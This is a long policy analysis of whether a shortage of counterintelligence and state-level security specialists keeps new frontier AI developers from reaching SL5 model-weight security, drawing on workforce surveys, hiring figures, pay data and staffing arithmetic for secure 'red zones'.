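| Warnings about foreign operations, and faster clearances for key industry staff | Intelligence agencies | No |
| Attack exercises every three months, using undiscovered software flaws, break-ins and deception | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Only in part, because commercial testers lack some state techniques |
| Better screening of employees | The federal cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies | In part, through private vetting |
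| Hardware that resists tampering and doesn't leak signals | Research agencies, with industry | It could fund research but not obtain classified methods |
| Safer versions of existing software | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Largely, given time and engineers |
| Highly secure data centres | The Defense or Energy Department, with industry | Perhaps, but Nevo thinks it unlikely |

The answers in the last column are partly a matter of judgement, but they suggest that the case for government rests mainly on the first two rows. A company might eventually buy much of what the other rows cover, though perhaps too slowly or at a price no single developer would pay.

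The data centres matter most to newcomers. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train them. A developer that discovered after training that its model was dangerous could move it to such a site in an emergency. A newcomer with access to one would not have to build its own secure building or staff it with guards and engineers. It would still have to protect its research, its employees, and the model during training.

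### How government help would reach newcomers

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how the US government could strengthen the industry's practices. They compared seven security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and card payments, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Nevo advised on this RAND study, so it is not fully independent of his proposal.

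They describe four approaches. Congress could impose standards on developers of high-risk models, enforced through inspections, government attack tests and penalties. They think this would provide the most security and have the best chance of stopping state attackers, but would burden companies the most. The government could instead set conditions only for developers that want to sell to it, or the industry could certify its own members. The lightest approach is voluntary cooperation, in which developers receive intelligence, government testing and access to official vetting programmes.

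Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict standards may favour well-resourced companies and create barriers for smaller ones. To limit the burden, they recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. These criteria conflict for a newcomer at the frontier. Its model may be as dangerous as an incumbent's, which would justify the strictest rules, but it also has a small staff, which would justify lighter ones. Government testing and vetting would help because the newcomer could then meet a strict standard with fewer specialists of its own.

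The voluntary approach could harm competition. An agency with limited staff would probably start with the companies whose models matter most. Nevo's proposal likewise offers help to frontier companies, large cloud providers and "strategically important" systems, which excludes a company that has yet to train its first model. If incumbents receive free warnings, tests and clearances and a newcomer does not, the newcomer bears a cost that incumbents do not. The government would then have created a barrier to entry even by Stigler's strict definition.

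If the problem is weak incentives, a newcomer can become as secure as the incumbents once its founders, investors or customers pay attention. Until then, newcomers will still enter with weak security, much as the incumbents did. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in mid-2026 that the US government would compel companies to do more. If only governments can supply what SL5 requires, a newcomer's prospects depend on whether it can get the same help as its rivals. A government programme open to all companies could make entry easier than it is today, while a selective one could keep newcomers out of the top of the market.

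Each of the three explanations might hold at a different security level. The main obstacle could be weak incentives at SL3, scarce expertise at SL4, and the need for government help at SL5. How much the shortage matters then depends on five factual questions.

| Question | Answer that would make the shortage decisive | Answer that would point to incentives | Answer that would point to government |
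|---|---|---|---|
| How many specialists exist, and how many does a developer need? | Very few exist, and even a small developer needs dozens | A handful can direct ordinary engineers | Even a full team can't reach SL5 alone |
| Who employs them? | Large companies and governments keep nearly all of them | Many would join a newcomer that took security seriously | Governments hold the vital ones and decide whether to lend them |
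| How long does it take to get cleared staff? | Longer than the newcomer's other preparations | Few posts need a clearance | Most posts need one, and officials choose whom to sponsor |
| Can training enlarge the pool in time? | No, because the experience takes many years to acquire | Yes, once employers ask for it | Only if governments share classified knowledge |
| Can outside firms or AI tools replace in-house specialists? | No, because only specialists can use them well | Yes, and any company willing to pay can buy them | Only up to SL4, because vendors haven't seen the best state attacks |

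## How many such specialists exist and how many a developer needs

A new developer aiming for SL5 probably needs about a dozen specialists, plus a larger number of people it can train itself. How hard it is to find a dozen depends on how many exist. The best-known figures are counts of security professionals in general, job advertisements or people with clearances, so a reader cannot tell from them whether there are 500 specialists worldwide or 5,000.

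### What the workforce figures count

A familiar estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that ISC2 surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers in 2024 and estimated that the world had 5.5 million cybersecurity workers, almost the same as in 2023, but needed 10.2 million, up from 9.5 million a year earlier. ISC2 called the difference of nearly five million people the "workforce gap".

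ISC2 calculated the gap by estimating, from what respondents said, how many professionals organisations needed and subtracting the number already working. The gap therefore includes jobs that nobody can apply for. For example, a manager who employs eight people and thinks twelve would be right adds four to the gap, even if she has no money to hire them. In 2024 the gap grew by 19 percent, while LinkedIn's data showed fewer new cybersecurity job advertisements in many countries, including the United States.

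ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on 16,029 responses, does not estimate the workforce gap, because respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff. When ISC2 asked why their teams lacked skills, 30 percent said they couldn't find people who had them, 29 percent said they couldn't afford enough people, and 10 percent said they had found suitable people but couldn't pay them. A frontier developer has the money, so only the first answer really applies to it. Even that answer mostly concerns work other than defending against intelligence services, since the skills respondents most often needed were AI and cloud security.

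Some people in the industry doubt that there is a general shortage. The SANS Institute quoted Helen Patton, a former security leader at Cisco, as saying that "we don't actually have a talent shortage in cybersecurity". In a 2026 survey of almost 1,000 people, SANS also found that skills gaps had overtaken staff shortages. SANS and ISC2 both earn money from training or certifying people, so they have a financial interest in this finding.

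Job advertisements are a better guide to what employers will pay for. CyberSeek, an American website, counts online advertisements for cybersecurity jobs. But such counts miss jobs filled through personal contacts, which may include many of those that go to former intelligence officers. An advertisement for a "security engineer" also may not show whether the job involves defending against state attackers.

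Estimating the number of specialists from these figures requires knowing what share of professionals have defended an organisation against a state. If one in a thousand of ISC2's 5.5 million has done so, there are 5,500 specialists; at one in ten thousand, there are 550.

The number of people with security clearances is also a poor guide to how many specialists exist. Millions of Americans hold a clearance, including soldiers, mechanics and office staff, while some specialists and nearly all foreigners do not. The number matters mainly for jobs that require a clearance, because it limits how many candidates could start without a new investigation.

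### What recruiters report

In 2026 The Indian Express reported that some firms that recruit security executives were turning clients away, partly because too few candidates were qualified. Austin Cowan of Heidrick & Struggles, who recruits for large American companies, said that roles he used to see once a year now came up every week. Michael Piacente of Hitch Partners said that requests for highly technical security executives had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn, and that his firm had turned down quite a few.

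A search firm would struggle with a sevenfold rise in requests even if candidates were plentiful, because its staff can run only so many searches at once. The clients wanted executives who had handled breaches and could review code, which is different from expertise in state-level defence. They wanted these skills largely because AI tools were introducing flaws into software and new models were getting better at finding them.

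The same article describes Brian Gaudenti, an engineer with more than ten years' experience who had left a job detecting and investigating threats at a large technology company. He struggled at first to find another job, then added AI projects to his portfolio and joined an AI start-up to build up its security team. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a shortage of executives doesn't always extend to the engineers below them. A newcomer with one experienced leader might find good people for that leader to train.

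Counterintelligence may be different, because few companies have ever done it. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, told Reuters that about 90 percent of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive, according to The Straits Times. His figure is off-the-cuff and covers only one kind of threat, but if it is even roughly right, most people with counterintelligence experience must have gained it in government or at a few unusual companies.

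### The SL5 Task Force as a partial view

The SL5 Task Force has brought together some of the people a newcomer would want to hire. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard, put the task force's technical track at 100 people. Nineteen contributors to the draft agreed to be named. Four of them work at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Four, including one of the Anthropic employees, used to work at Google or Google DeepMind. Another, Rob Joyce, was cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Several hold senior posts at small technology companies, so not everyone in the field prefers a large employer.

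The list of volunteers leaves out many specialists. People usually join such a group because an organiser knows them, their employer allows it and they have time. Serving intelligence officers can seldom publish their names, and specialists in other countries have less reason to join a project meant for American developers. The list was also unfinished, as Thiergart and colleagues note. It may include people who are not specialists, since the technical track is open to AI researchers and programme managers. Anthropic's share of the list, four names out of 19, may not match its share of the field, because one enthusiastic member may have brought in three colleagues.

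In May 2025 Thiergart described the group as having around 40 people. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the project, gives about 50 for the technical and executive tracks together. By March 2026 the draft standard gave 100 for the technical track alone. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the work involved more than 100 security engineering specialists, some from the US intelligence community. The number of experienced people in the world is very unlikely to have doubled in ten months, so it is more likely that the organisers kept finding people they hadn't yet approached. This suggests that the whole pool is larger than 100.

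Even a pool of several hundred specialists might contain few candidates for a particular job. The institute lists five working groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. If the 100 members were spread evenly, each group would have 20. A newcomer looking for someone to run its defence against foreign recruiters could perhaps consider only the 20 in the personnel group.

### How many people a protected zone needs

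In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues place all hardware on the SL5 network, and every point from which staff can use it, inside secure rooms called "red zones". Only "custodians", people with the company's highest vetting level, may enter a zone unescorted. Two authorised people must be present "at all times".

Suppose each zone has two posts that must be filled day and night. A week has 168 hours and a working week 40, so keeping one post filled takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If each person is away for eight weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the number rises to 4.2 × 52/44, or about five. Two posts therefore take about ten custodians per zone. That would be 10 percent of a 100-person entrant's staff, but only 0.2 percent of a 5,000-person incumbent's.

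The rule may require much less. Two-person rules usually exist so that nobody is alone with something valuable, and an empty, locked room meets that aim. The draft also calls for motion sensors inside the zones, which would be of little use if two people were always there. It allows guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm instead of five if staff lock sensitive material away whenever the room is empty. Some zones, then, will apparently be empty at times. A company that opened its zone for only 40 hours a week would need two custodians, or three to cover absences.

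Escorts could push the number up again. Researchers who use the SL5 network must work inside a zone, and a custodian must continuously escort anyone without the highest vetting level. The draft doesn't say how many people one custodian may escort. If the limit is five, an entrant with 40 researchers without that vetting in the zone during the day needs eight escorts, and an incumbent with 1,000 needs 200. The two custodians already on duty can serve as escorts, so the entrant needs six more custodians and the incumbent 198 more. That brings the totals to 16 and 208, ignoring the escorts' own holidays.

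| Arrangement | Custodians at a 100-person entrant | Custodians at a 5,000-person incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| One zone, open 40 hours a week | 3 (3%) | 3 (0.06%) |
| One zone, two custodians day and night | 10 (10%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| Two zones, such as an office and a data centre, day and night | 20 (20%) | 20 (0.4%) |
| One zone, day and night, with escorts for researchers | 16 (16%) | 208 (4.2%) |

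Without escorts, the rule takes up a share of the entrant's staff 50 times as large as the incumbent's. With escorts, the entrant's share is only about four times as large. An incumbent would probably also need more zones, because it has more sites. Either company could use fewer escorts by giving more researchers the highest vetting level, so that they could accompany one another. The burden is still heavier for a small company, but comparing 10 percent with 0.2 percent exaggerates the difference.

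### Custodians, architects and counterintelligence leads

Custodians don't have to be specialists. They need to be trustworthy, follow procedures exactly and notice when a colleague doesn't. They escort visitors, and when an operation on the weights needs two people's approval, at least one of them must be a custodian. A data-centre technician who has never faced a state attacker could learn this work, although the company would still have to vet her. Nevo proposes pilot data centres partly to train staff. The newcomer must therefore pay for the ten custodians in the example, but it doesn't have to recruit them from the few people with experience of state-level defence.

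Much of the other work is similar. The draft requires automated screening of all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people then have to review what is flagged. If the screening flags 10,000 items a day and each takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 42 reviewers working eight hours each. The draft also allows the company to review only a sample. A 5 percent sample would take about 17 hours a day, or two to three reviewers. Ordinary staff could do most of this once an expert had designed the checks. The expert is needed because, according to the draft, the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

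Security architects are one of two kinds of specialist who are much harder to train quickly. They decide where the zones go, what data may leave them and which security features to request from chip makers. Their mistakes are expensive because a company cannot easily rebuild a data centre or change a finished chip. An architect who has never seen how intelligence services get into data centres may leave a way in.

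Counterintelligence leads decide what employees must report and when a series of small incidents justifies suspending somebody's access. They must act soon enough to stop a spy, but not so readily that they drive away innocent researchers. People learn this judgement from real cases, and most companies have few. The lawyers, personnel managers and guards who work with these leads don't need the same background.

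An SL5 defence draws on about six professions, including counterintelligence and network engineering. A developer that hired a lead and a deputy for each would need about 12 specialists, close to RAND's minimum of ten for SL4.

The number could be lower, because one person may cover both building security and signal leakage, and much of that work ends once the site is finished. It could be higher if experienced intrusion hunters had to be on duty day and night, since each round-the-clock post takes five people. Eight to twenty specialists seems reasonable for a small company.

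The little that is known about real teams doesn't show how many specialists a developer needs. Anthropic's whole security team had only a few dozen people in 2024, so 12 specialists would have been a large part of it. But Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence posts in 2026, according to CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*. Either two counterintelligence specialists are too few even for a small company, or most of the 33 do supporting work or are needed only because of Anthropic's size.

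If 12 is about right, a newcomer making two hires a month would find its specialists in six months, instead of the 20 months in the earlier example, where it needed 40. But it would need the architects first. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if somebody planned the buildings and hardware years earlier. The newcomer can recruit most of its custodians during construction.

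### Data that would settle the size of the pool

A newcomer can hire only people who are willing to move. Suppose 5 percent of specialists change employers each year. In a pool of 5,500, that is 275 people, and a newcomer looking for 12 would have to attract about 4 percent of them. In a pool of 550, it is only 27 or 28 people, and the newcomer would have to attract about 44 percent. The shortage would be a nuisance with the larger pool, but with the smaller one it might keep the company out of frontier AI.

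ISC2 could narrow the range by adding a survey question that asks whether respondents have spent at least a year defending an organisation against attackers whom a government or a reputable security firm had linked to a state. Among 16,029 respondents, about 16 would say yes if one in a thousand has this experience, but only one or two if one in ten thousand does. The survey would still miss people whose agencies forbid them to answer, and many counterintelligence officers, who may not think of themselves as cybersecurity professionals.

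Two overlapping lists would provide another estimate. Biologists use this method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one list has A specialists, another has B and C people appear on both, the size of the pool is roughly

(A × B) / C

Suppose 100 specialists belong to the Task Force, 200 have taken a particular government course and ten have done both. The estimated total would be 100 × 200 / 10 = 2,000 specialists. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Specialists who know one another tend to join the same groups, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An intelligence agency could compare the lists privately and publish only the totals.

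AI developers already have more useful information in their recruitment records: how many qualified people applied for each specialist post, how long it stayed open and how many candidates refused an offer. If a little-known company could fill a senior counterintelligence post in two months from five qualified applicants, counterintelligence specialists would not be too scarce for a newcomer, however many there were in total. If such posts stayed open for a year whatever the salary offered, even a need for 12 people could hinder a company.

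## Whether large companies and governments take most of the specialists

A newcomer that needs about a dozen specialists must recruit people who are willing to move and haven't accepted a better offer. In 2026 the leading AI companies hired counterintelligence staff faster than before, though the published figures amount to tens of people. Google, other large technology companies and government agencies probably employ many more people with relevant experience. A newcomer could hire some of them unless they never leave or always move to the same few employers.

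### Counterintelligence hires at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

The figures come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring trends. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala describes them as Revelio data compiled by Reuters, and CzechCrunch also credits Revelio. The Reuters story gives a pay range but not the counts, both in the version The Straits Times published and in a later one, Boursorama's *Offres d'emploi*. The newspapers apparently all rely on one dataset, so their agreement doesn't confirm the numbers.

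| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Both outlets describe these figures as the number of people hired each year, not total staff. If so, Anthropic hired 56 people in under three years, and the three companies together hired 71 in 2026. Hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 2.4 times in one year, with six weeks of that year remaining.

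Part of the rise may come from changes in job titles. Revelio told Reuters that counterintelligence hiring was new at frontier AI firms and that these firms had posted more "explicit" roles in the last couple of years. If a company that used to advertise for a security investigator now puts "counterintelligence" in the title, a count based on titles goes up even if the work is the same.

Some of the jobs may also have little to do with protecting models. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* describes an Anthropic advertisement for an "Enterprise Intelligence Specialist", paid $180,000 to $230,000 a year to identify threats from activism, terrorism and industrial espionage. Anthropic's security operations centre once learned of a protest an hour before it began and rerouted an executive. ServerNews' *Anthropic ищет аналитика для оценки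 геополитических рисков* describes a similar post for a geopolitical analyst with five to eight years' experience to assess the risks of staff travel, foreign expansion and new sites. People in these jobs mainly protect employees and buildings, and Revelio's count may include some of them.

Revelio's count also leaves out intrusion hunters, network engineers and hardware specialists, who don't normally have counterintelligence posts but whom a newcomer also needs. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*, Anthropic said in 2025 that it was looking for experts in incident response and advanced persistent threats. It also planned to search its offices for listening devices and to teach employees about insider risk. Anthropic was evidently hiring for defence against spies, in professions the count doesn't cover, well before the reports of November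 2026.

Even so, a pool of 550 specialists with 5 percent annual turnover would produce only 27 or 28 moves a year across all the professions, whereas three companies made 71 hires in one profession in less than eleven months. Either the pool is larger than 550, or specialists are moving more often, or many of the 71 are not specialists. A newcomer would benefit if the pool were larger or if incumbents had taken fewer specialists than the figures suggest. More frequent moves would help only if people who had just joined Anthropic or OpenAI were willing to move again.

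### What the pay shows

Reuters reported that most salaries for these jobs run from $200,000 to about $500,000. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder said top corporate security chiefs earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. Her figure covers large companies in general, and both it and her remarks on scarcity come from someone who earns her living recruiting such people.

A well-funded newcomer could pay these amounts. Even paying a security chief $4 million would add only 0.8 percent to a $500 million training budget, and a start-up can pay part of the package in its own stock instead of cash.

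The same companies pay far more when they compete hard for staff, as they do for AI researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. When employees considered leaving for SSI, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more. Even the top of the usual salary range for a counterintelligence specialist is a twentieth of what those top researchers earn. Stock may narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

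An incumbent with tens of billions of dollars at stake could justify paying a specialist far more than $500,000, but it usually doesn't. It may find enough candidates who accept less, which would mean the shortage is milder than recruiters suggest. Or its managers may still put a low value on security, and pay could rise sharply once they change their minds. Salaries alone don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a newcomer would benefit from hiring early, before incumbents start to pay specialists as they pay researchers.

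Incumbents could also use contracts to delay specialists from joining competitors. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses that kept some AI researchers from working for rivals for six to twelve months, on full pay. If incumbents applied such clauses to security staff, a newcomer could wait up to a year for each specialist it recruited from them, though the clauses would not affect recruits from government.

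### Advisers, policy staff and agent-security teams

News reports about AI companies hiring former intelligence officials often lead with famous names. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic put David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, on the national security advisory council it launched in August 2025. A director can ask whether the company's defences are good enough, and an adviser can warn it about a foreign service's habits, but neither does the daily work of investigating suspicious contacts or deciding what data may leave a network.

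These appointments therefore take almost nobody out of the market for full-time defenders, but they could have a larger effect on recruitment. Someone who ran a department at the NSA knows which of its former staff are good, and those people may answer his call but ignore a stranger's. A newcomer could get the same advantage by persuading one respected former official to join its board, which costs less than outbidding Anthropic for a whole team.

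Other former officials work on policy or sales. The Revolving Door Project, an American group that tracks moves between government and business, lists several at Anthropic. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, runs the company's work with civilian federal agencies. Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council. They may hold or have held clearances and know a lot about foreign threats, but they don't have the experience of a counterintelligence lead or a security architect.

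Three founders of the start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta's AI laboratory in 2026 with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Virtue AI made tools that attack AI systems automatically to find weaknesses, and others that block harmful behaviour while a system is running. This work protects users from an AI agent and the agent from manipulation. It overlaps with defence against intelligence services when an agent has access to a company's secrets, because a spy might try to trick the agent into revealing them. But an expert in agent behaviour is unlikely to know how to inspect a chip for tampering or recognise that a foreign service is trying to recruit an employee.

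How Meta hired them could matter more to a newcomer than their skills. Meta hired the team without buying the company, as it had done with another start-up, Dreamer, in March. If an incumbent did this to a small firm of former intelligence officers, one deal would remove a dozen specialists from the market, and the firm's other clients would lose their supplier.

### Cloud companies, chip firms and smaller employers

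Google employed people to do this work long before counterintelligence jobs became fashionable at AI start-ups. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026), who runs the Google Threat Intelligence Group, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the group defends the company, its users and its customers. The group had recently seen a hacking team with suspected links to China use AI agents against Asian technology firms. It had also seen a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse ways of exploiting software flaws. Analysts whose job is to track such groups gain experience that most security engineers lack.

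Google DeepMind benefits from this experience without recruiting for it. Joyce said her group works closely with the laboratory and shares what it learns from countering attackers, although her example was about making models harder to misuse rather than guarding their weights. A newcomer has no parent company with thousands of customers under attack, so it sees only the attacks on itself.

The established companies also share some of what they learn about vulnerabilities and threats through a private channel maintained by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body run by Chris Meserole, who testified at the same hearing as Joyce. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Specialists at a company without access to the channel would have less information, which might put some of them off joining that company. The Forum could remove this disadvantage by admitting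 the company or letting it use the channel.

Chip companies also want these specialists. ASML has set up an Intelligence Fusion Centre, and in 2024 it hired Sebastian Reyn, a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence. According to its public filings, its broader security workforce has grown rapidly over the past decade. ASML began building up its security before the recent rush, and Hans Horan of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies told Reuters that the company is relatively sophisticated "because it is constantly targeted". Employers like ASML hire experienced people, but they also give other security staff experience, and some of those staff later leave.

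Some experienced specialists prefer a small firm, or their own, to a larger employer. Aernout Reijmer left his post as ASML's security chief in September 2025 and now heads CyberAlloy, a cybersecurity collaboration business. Two other people Reuters interviewed had also left large institutions for specialist firms. Christopher Falkenberg runs his own company, and Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer, works for the consultancy Control Risks. These three are not a representative sample, because employees of AI companies often can't speak freely and reporters tend to interview consultants instead. But several of the volunteers who helped draft the SL5 standard also held senior posts at small technology companies.

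However, a company that can hire a specialist as a consultant may not be able to hire the same person full-time. A former CIA officer who advises twenty companies may not want to drop the others to work for one. Small compute providers, which rent out AI chips, would be a better test, because they have to protect their customers' models and compete with Google for full-time staff. If they can recruit experienced security chiefs, a new AI developer with similar money probably can too.

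Demand from chip companies may keep growing. Reijmer guesses that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. If that is right, many companies that might compete for specialists have not yet started looking for them.

### Why governments lose specialists

Intelligence agencies probably employ more people with experience of defending against state-level attackers than AI companies do. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, seems at first to contradict this. Based on interviews with officials and outside experts, it concludes that the US government is short of AI security specialists and that the vast majority of them work elsewhere, mostly in companies.

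The disagreement arises because the institute counts anyone with the technical expertise to handle AI-related threats to national security, including researchers who study why a model deceives its users or how somebody might use one to design a pathogen. Far more of those people work at AI companies than at the NSA. On cybersecurity alone, the institute found that the government has strong talent but lacks people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. A newcomer wants some of the cybersecurity specialists that the government has plenty of, and its own researchers can teach them about AI.

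The institute notes that the NSA's secrecy makes it hard to estimate how many specialists the agency has, and its interviewees said that even the government has no full list of its cleared AI security professionals. The civilian groups the institute could describe are tiny. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, had just over 20 staff.

Government agencies compete poorly for specialists who also have offers from companies. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, just below the bottom of the range that Reuters reported for counterintelligence jobs at AI firms, although agencies can pay more for some cybersecurity posts. Agencies are also slower to hire. A company new to frontier AI could make an offer within weeks, whereas the institute found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months.

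People who leave government may also find it hard to return. AI companies usually give their employees stock, and federal conflict-of-interest rules can bar an employee who joins the government from working on matters that affect its value. She might have to sell shares she expects to become much more valuable. The institute describes this as a steep barrier to borrowing private-sector staff, even for a short emergency. People who have left government therefore tend to stay on the private market, where newcomers also recruit.

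### Departures from government since 2025

Budget cuts and changing priorities have also pushed people out of government. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published in June 2026, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its staff in a year. CISA defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Horizon runs fellowships that place technical experts in government, so it has a reason to emphasize staffing gaps, but the loss would be large even if the true figure were somewhat lower.

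Only some of those who left would suit a newcomer. Suppose an agency of 3,000 people loses a third of its staff within a year, and one in 20 of those who leave has worked on intrusions by foreign states. Then 50 specialists would become available, compared with the 71 counterintelligence hires at the three AI and chip companies. The one in 20 is a guess, and some of the 50 will retire or go to government contractors. The example shows only that cuts at a single agency could release about as many people as the best-known AI employers are hiring.

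Most counterintelligence officers work outside CISA, and the main US agency for catching foreign spies is the FBI. According to The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*, the bureau reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, a figure Senator Mark Warner obtained from the bureau. Former agents said that counterintelligence specialists with deep knowledge of China, Russia and Iran were regularly taking turns on immigration cases. The White House had also proposed cutting the FBI's budget by more than $500 million. Experienced specialists moved to immigration work might well consider job offers from AI companies, even ones they had never heard of.

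These figures provide little information about the NSA and Cyber Command (the military's cyber force), whose staff know the most about how capable states break into networks. If even a few dozen of them left, that could matter more to a newcomer than hundreds of departures from CISA.

The government is also recruiting. An executive order in June 2026 directed the government's personnel office to hire more cybersecurity staff through Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for a limited time. An accompanying memorandum ordered the creation of a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom the government can call on. According to Amar Ujala, which cites The Washington Post, the Pentagon is also planning a programme in which intelligence officers would work under cover as corporate executives. Such a programme would compete directly for people skilled in human intelligence.

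Tech Force might eventually help newcomers, since its members return to the job market with government experience. The reserve could hurt newcomers, because the government would probably call up their specialists during the crisis in which they were needed. Losing two specialists would cut a newcomer's team of 12 by a sixth, but an incumbent's team of 100 by only a fiftieth.

Governments can quickly lose the specialists they recruit. The Department of Homeland Security rapidly hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure. Former officials don't all go to whichever company pays most. The corps's leader, for example, went to US Digital Response, a non-profit.

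### Anthropic engineers at the NSA

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt its Mythos model for the agency and help staff use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* adds that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report and that Anthropic did not comment.

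The arrangement may not have lasted in that form. Later the same month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency could no longer use the newer model.

The six engineers Anthropic lent to the NSA hardly change the number of specialists available to others, because they still worked for Anthropic and their expertise was in its model. The NSA seems to have needed people from Anthropic who know AI well enough to apply it to cyber operations, and the Institute for Law & AI says the government lacks such people.

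But the engineers might learn something valuable by helping an intelligence service attack networks. They would see what a capable state looks for and which defences slow it down, and like former officials they would keep that judgement afterwards. Only a company with a model that the NSA wants can place staff there in this way, so a newcomer can't do the same until it has built such a model.

### Whether agencies drain the market or feed it

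Agencies both keep specialists from other employers and supply them, because they employ specialists for years and most of those people gained their experience there. Suppose an agency trains 50 specialists a year and each stays for ten years. It employs 500 at any time, and 50 leave each year. If better offers and low morale cut the average stay to six years, the agency ends up with 300 specialists, and an extra 200 enter the market during the change. After that, 50 leave each year as before, because the agency still trains only 50 a year.

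The departures of 2025 and 2026 may therefore give companies a temporary surplus of specialists. A newcomer would find it easier to recruit while agencies are shrinking than five years later. If the agency in this example also cut its training from 50 people a year to 30, departures would eventually fall to 30 a year. The people leaving would also have less experience, six years instead of ten, and an FBI agent who had spent part of that time on immigration cases would have even less relevant experience.

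Specialists who stay in government can still help companies. According to Horizon, the June memorandum requires the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff and securing data centres. One NSA expert might then help several developers in a year, whereas an expert hired by an incumbent would normally work only for that company. Whether newcomers benefit depends on whether the NSA offers this help to companies that don't yet have a frontier model.

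### Moves that would show newcomers shut out

A finding that incumbents make most of the hires would not show that newcomers have more trouble hiring, because incumbents have far more jobs to fill. Suppose incumbents advertise 140 specialist posts in a year and fill 70, while newcomers advertise ten and fill five. Newcomers have made less than 7 percent of the hires, but each group has filled half its posts. If newcomers had advertised 50 posts at similar pay and still filled only five, they would have filled 10 percent of their posts, compared with 50 percent for incumbents. That would be good evidence that specialists were avoiding newcomers or that incumbents had hired them first.

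It would also help to know how specialists later move between newcomers and incumbents. If most specialists who joined newcomers left for incumbents within a year or two, and almost nobody moved the other way, newcomers would be paying to recruit people who soon worked for their rivals. The comparison must account for the size of each group. If incumbents had 400 specialists and newcomers had 20, two departures from each group would be a loss of 0.5 percent for incumbents and 10 percent for newcomers.

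A newcomer's chance of hiring specialists who leave government depends on where they go. If 90 out of every 100 went straight to an incumbent, newcomers would be choosing from the remaining ten, some of whom would want to retire or work as consultants. If 40 went to security firms, banks, chip companies and start-ups, a newcomer would have a reasonable chance of finding the dozen it needs over a couple of years.

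Large retention offers to counterintelligence leads would be an early warning that incumbents had begun to see them as hard to replace. OpenAI reportedly spent heavily to keep researchers from joining SSI, a start-up, although presumably it did so because SSI could attract them. A newcomer whose counterintelligence candidates repeatedly accepted such offers from their current employers would struggle to hire even if it paid generously.

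None of this would prove much unless newcomers were trying to hire specialists. If a start-up has none because it never advertised for any, other employers' recruitment isn't the cause. Incumbents had few before 2024 for the same reason.

The most useful missing fact about the 71 hires is their previous employer. If 60 of them came from government, the companies have brought new people into the private market, and a newcomer might hire some of them when they next change jobs. If 60 instead came from other AI and chip companies, mostly the same people are moving between employers, and a newcomer would have to hire specialists away from a company that wants to keep them.

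## How long it takes to get cleared staff

A former official who joins a new AI developer loses her access to classified information, though she keeps her judgement. Before she can regain access, or a colleague can get it for the first time, the government must approve the company and then the person. In the spring of 2026, approving the person took an average of eight months for a Top Secret clearance. Higher pay doesn't speed this up, and a company without classified work usually can't start the process.

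### The search for a sponsor

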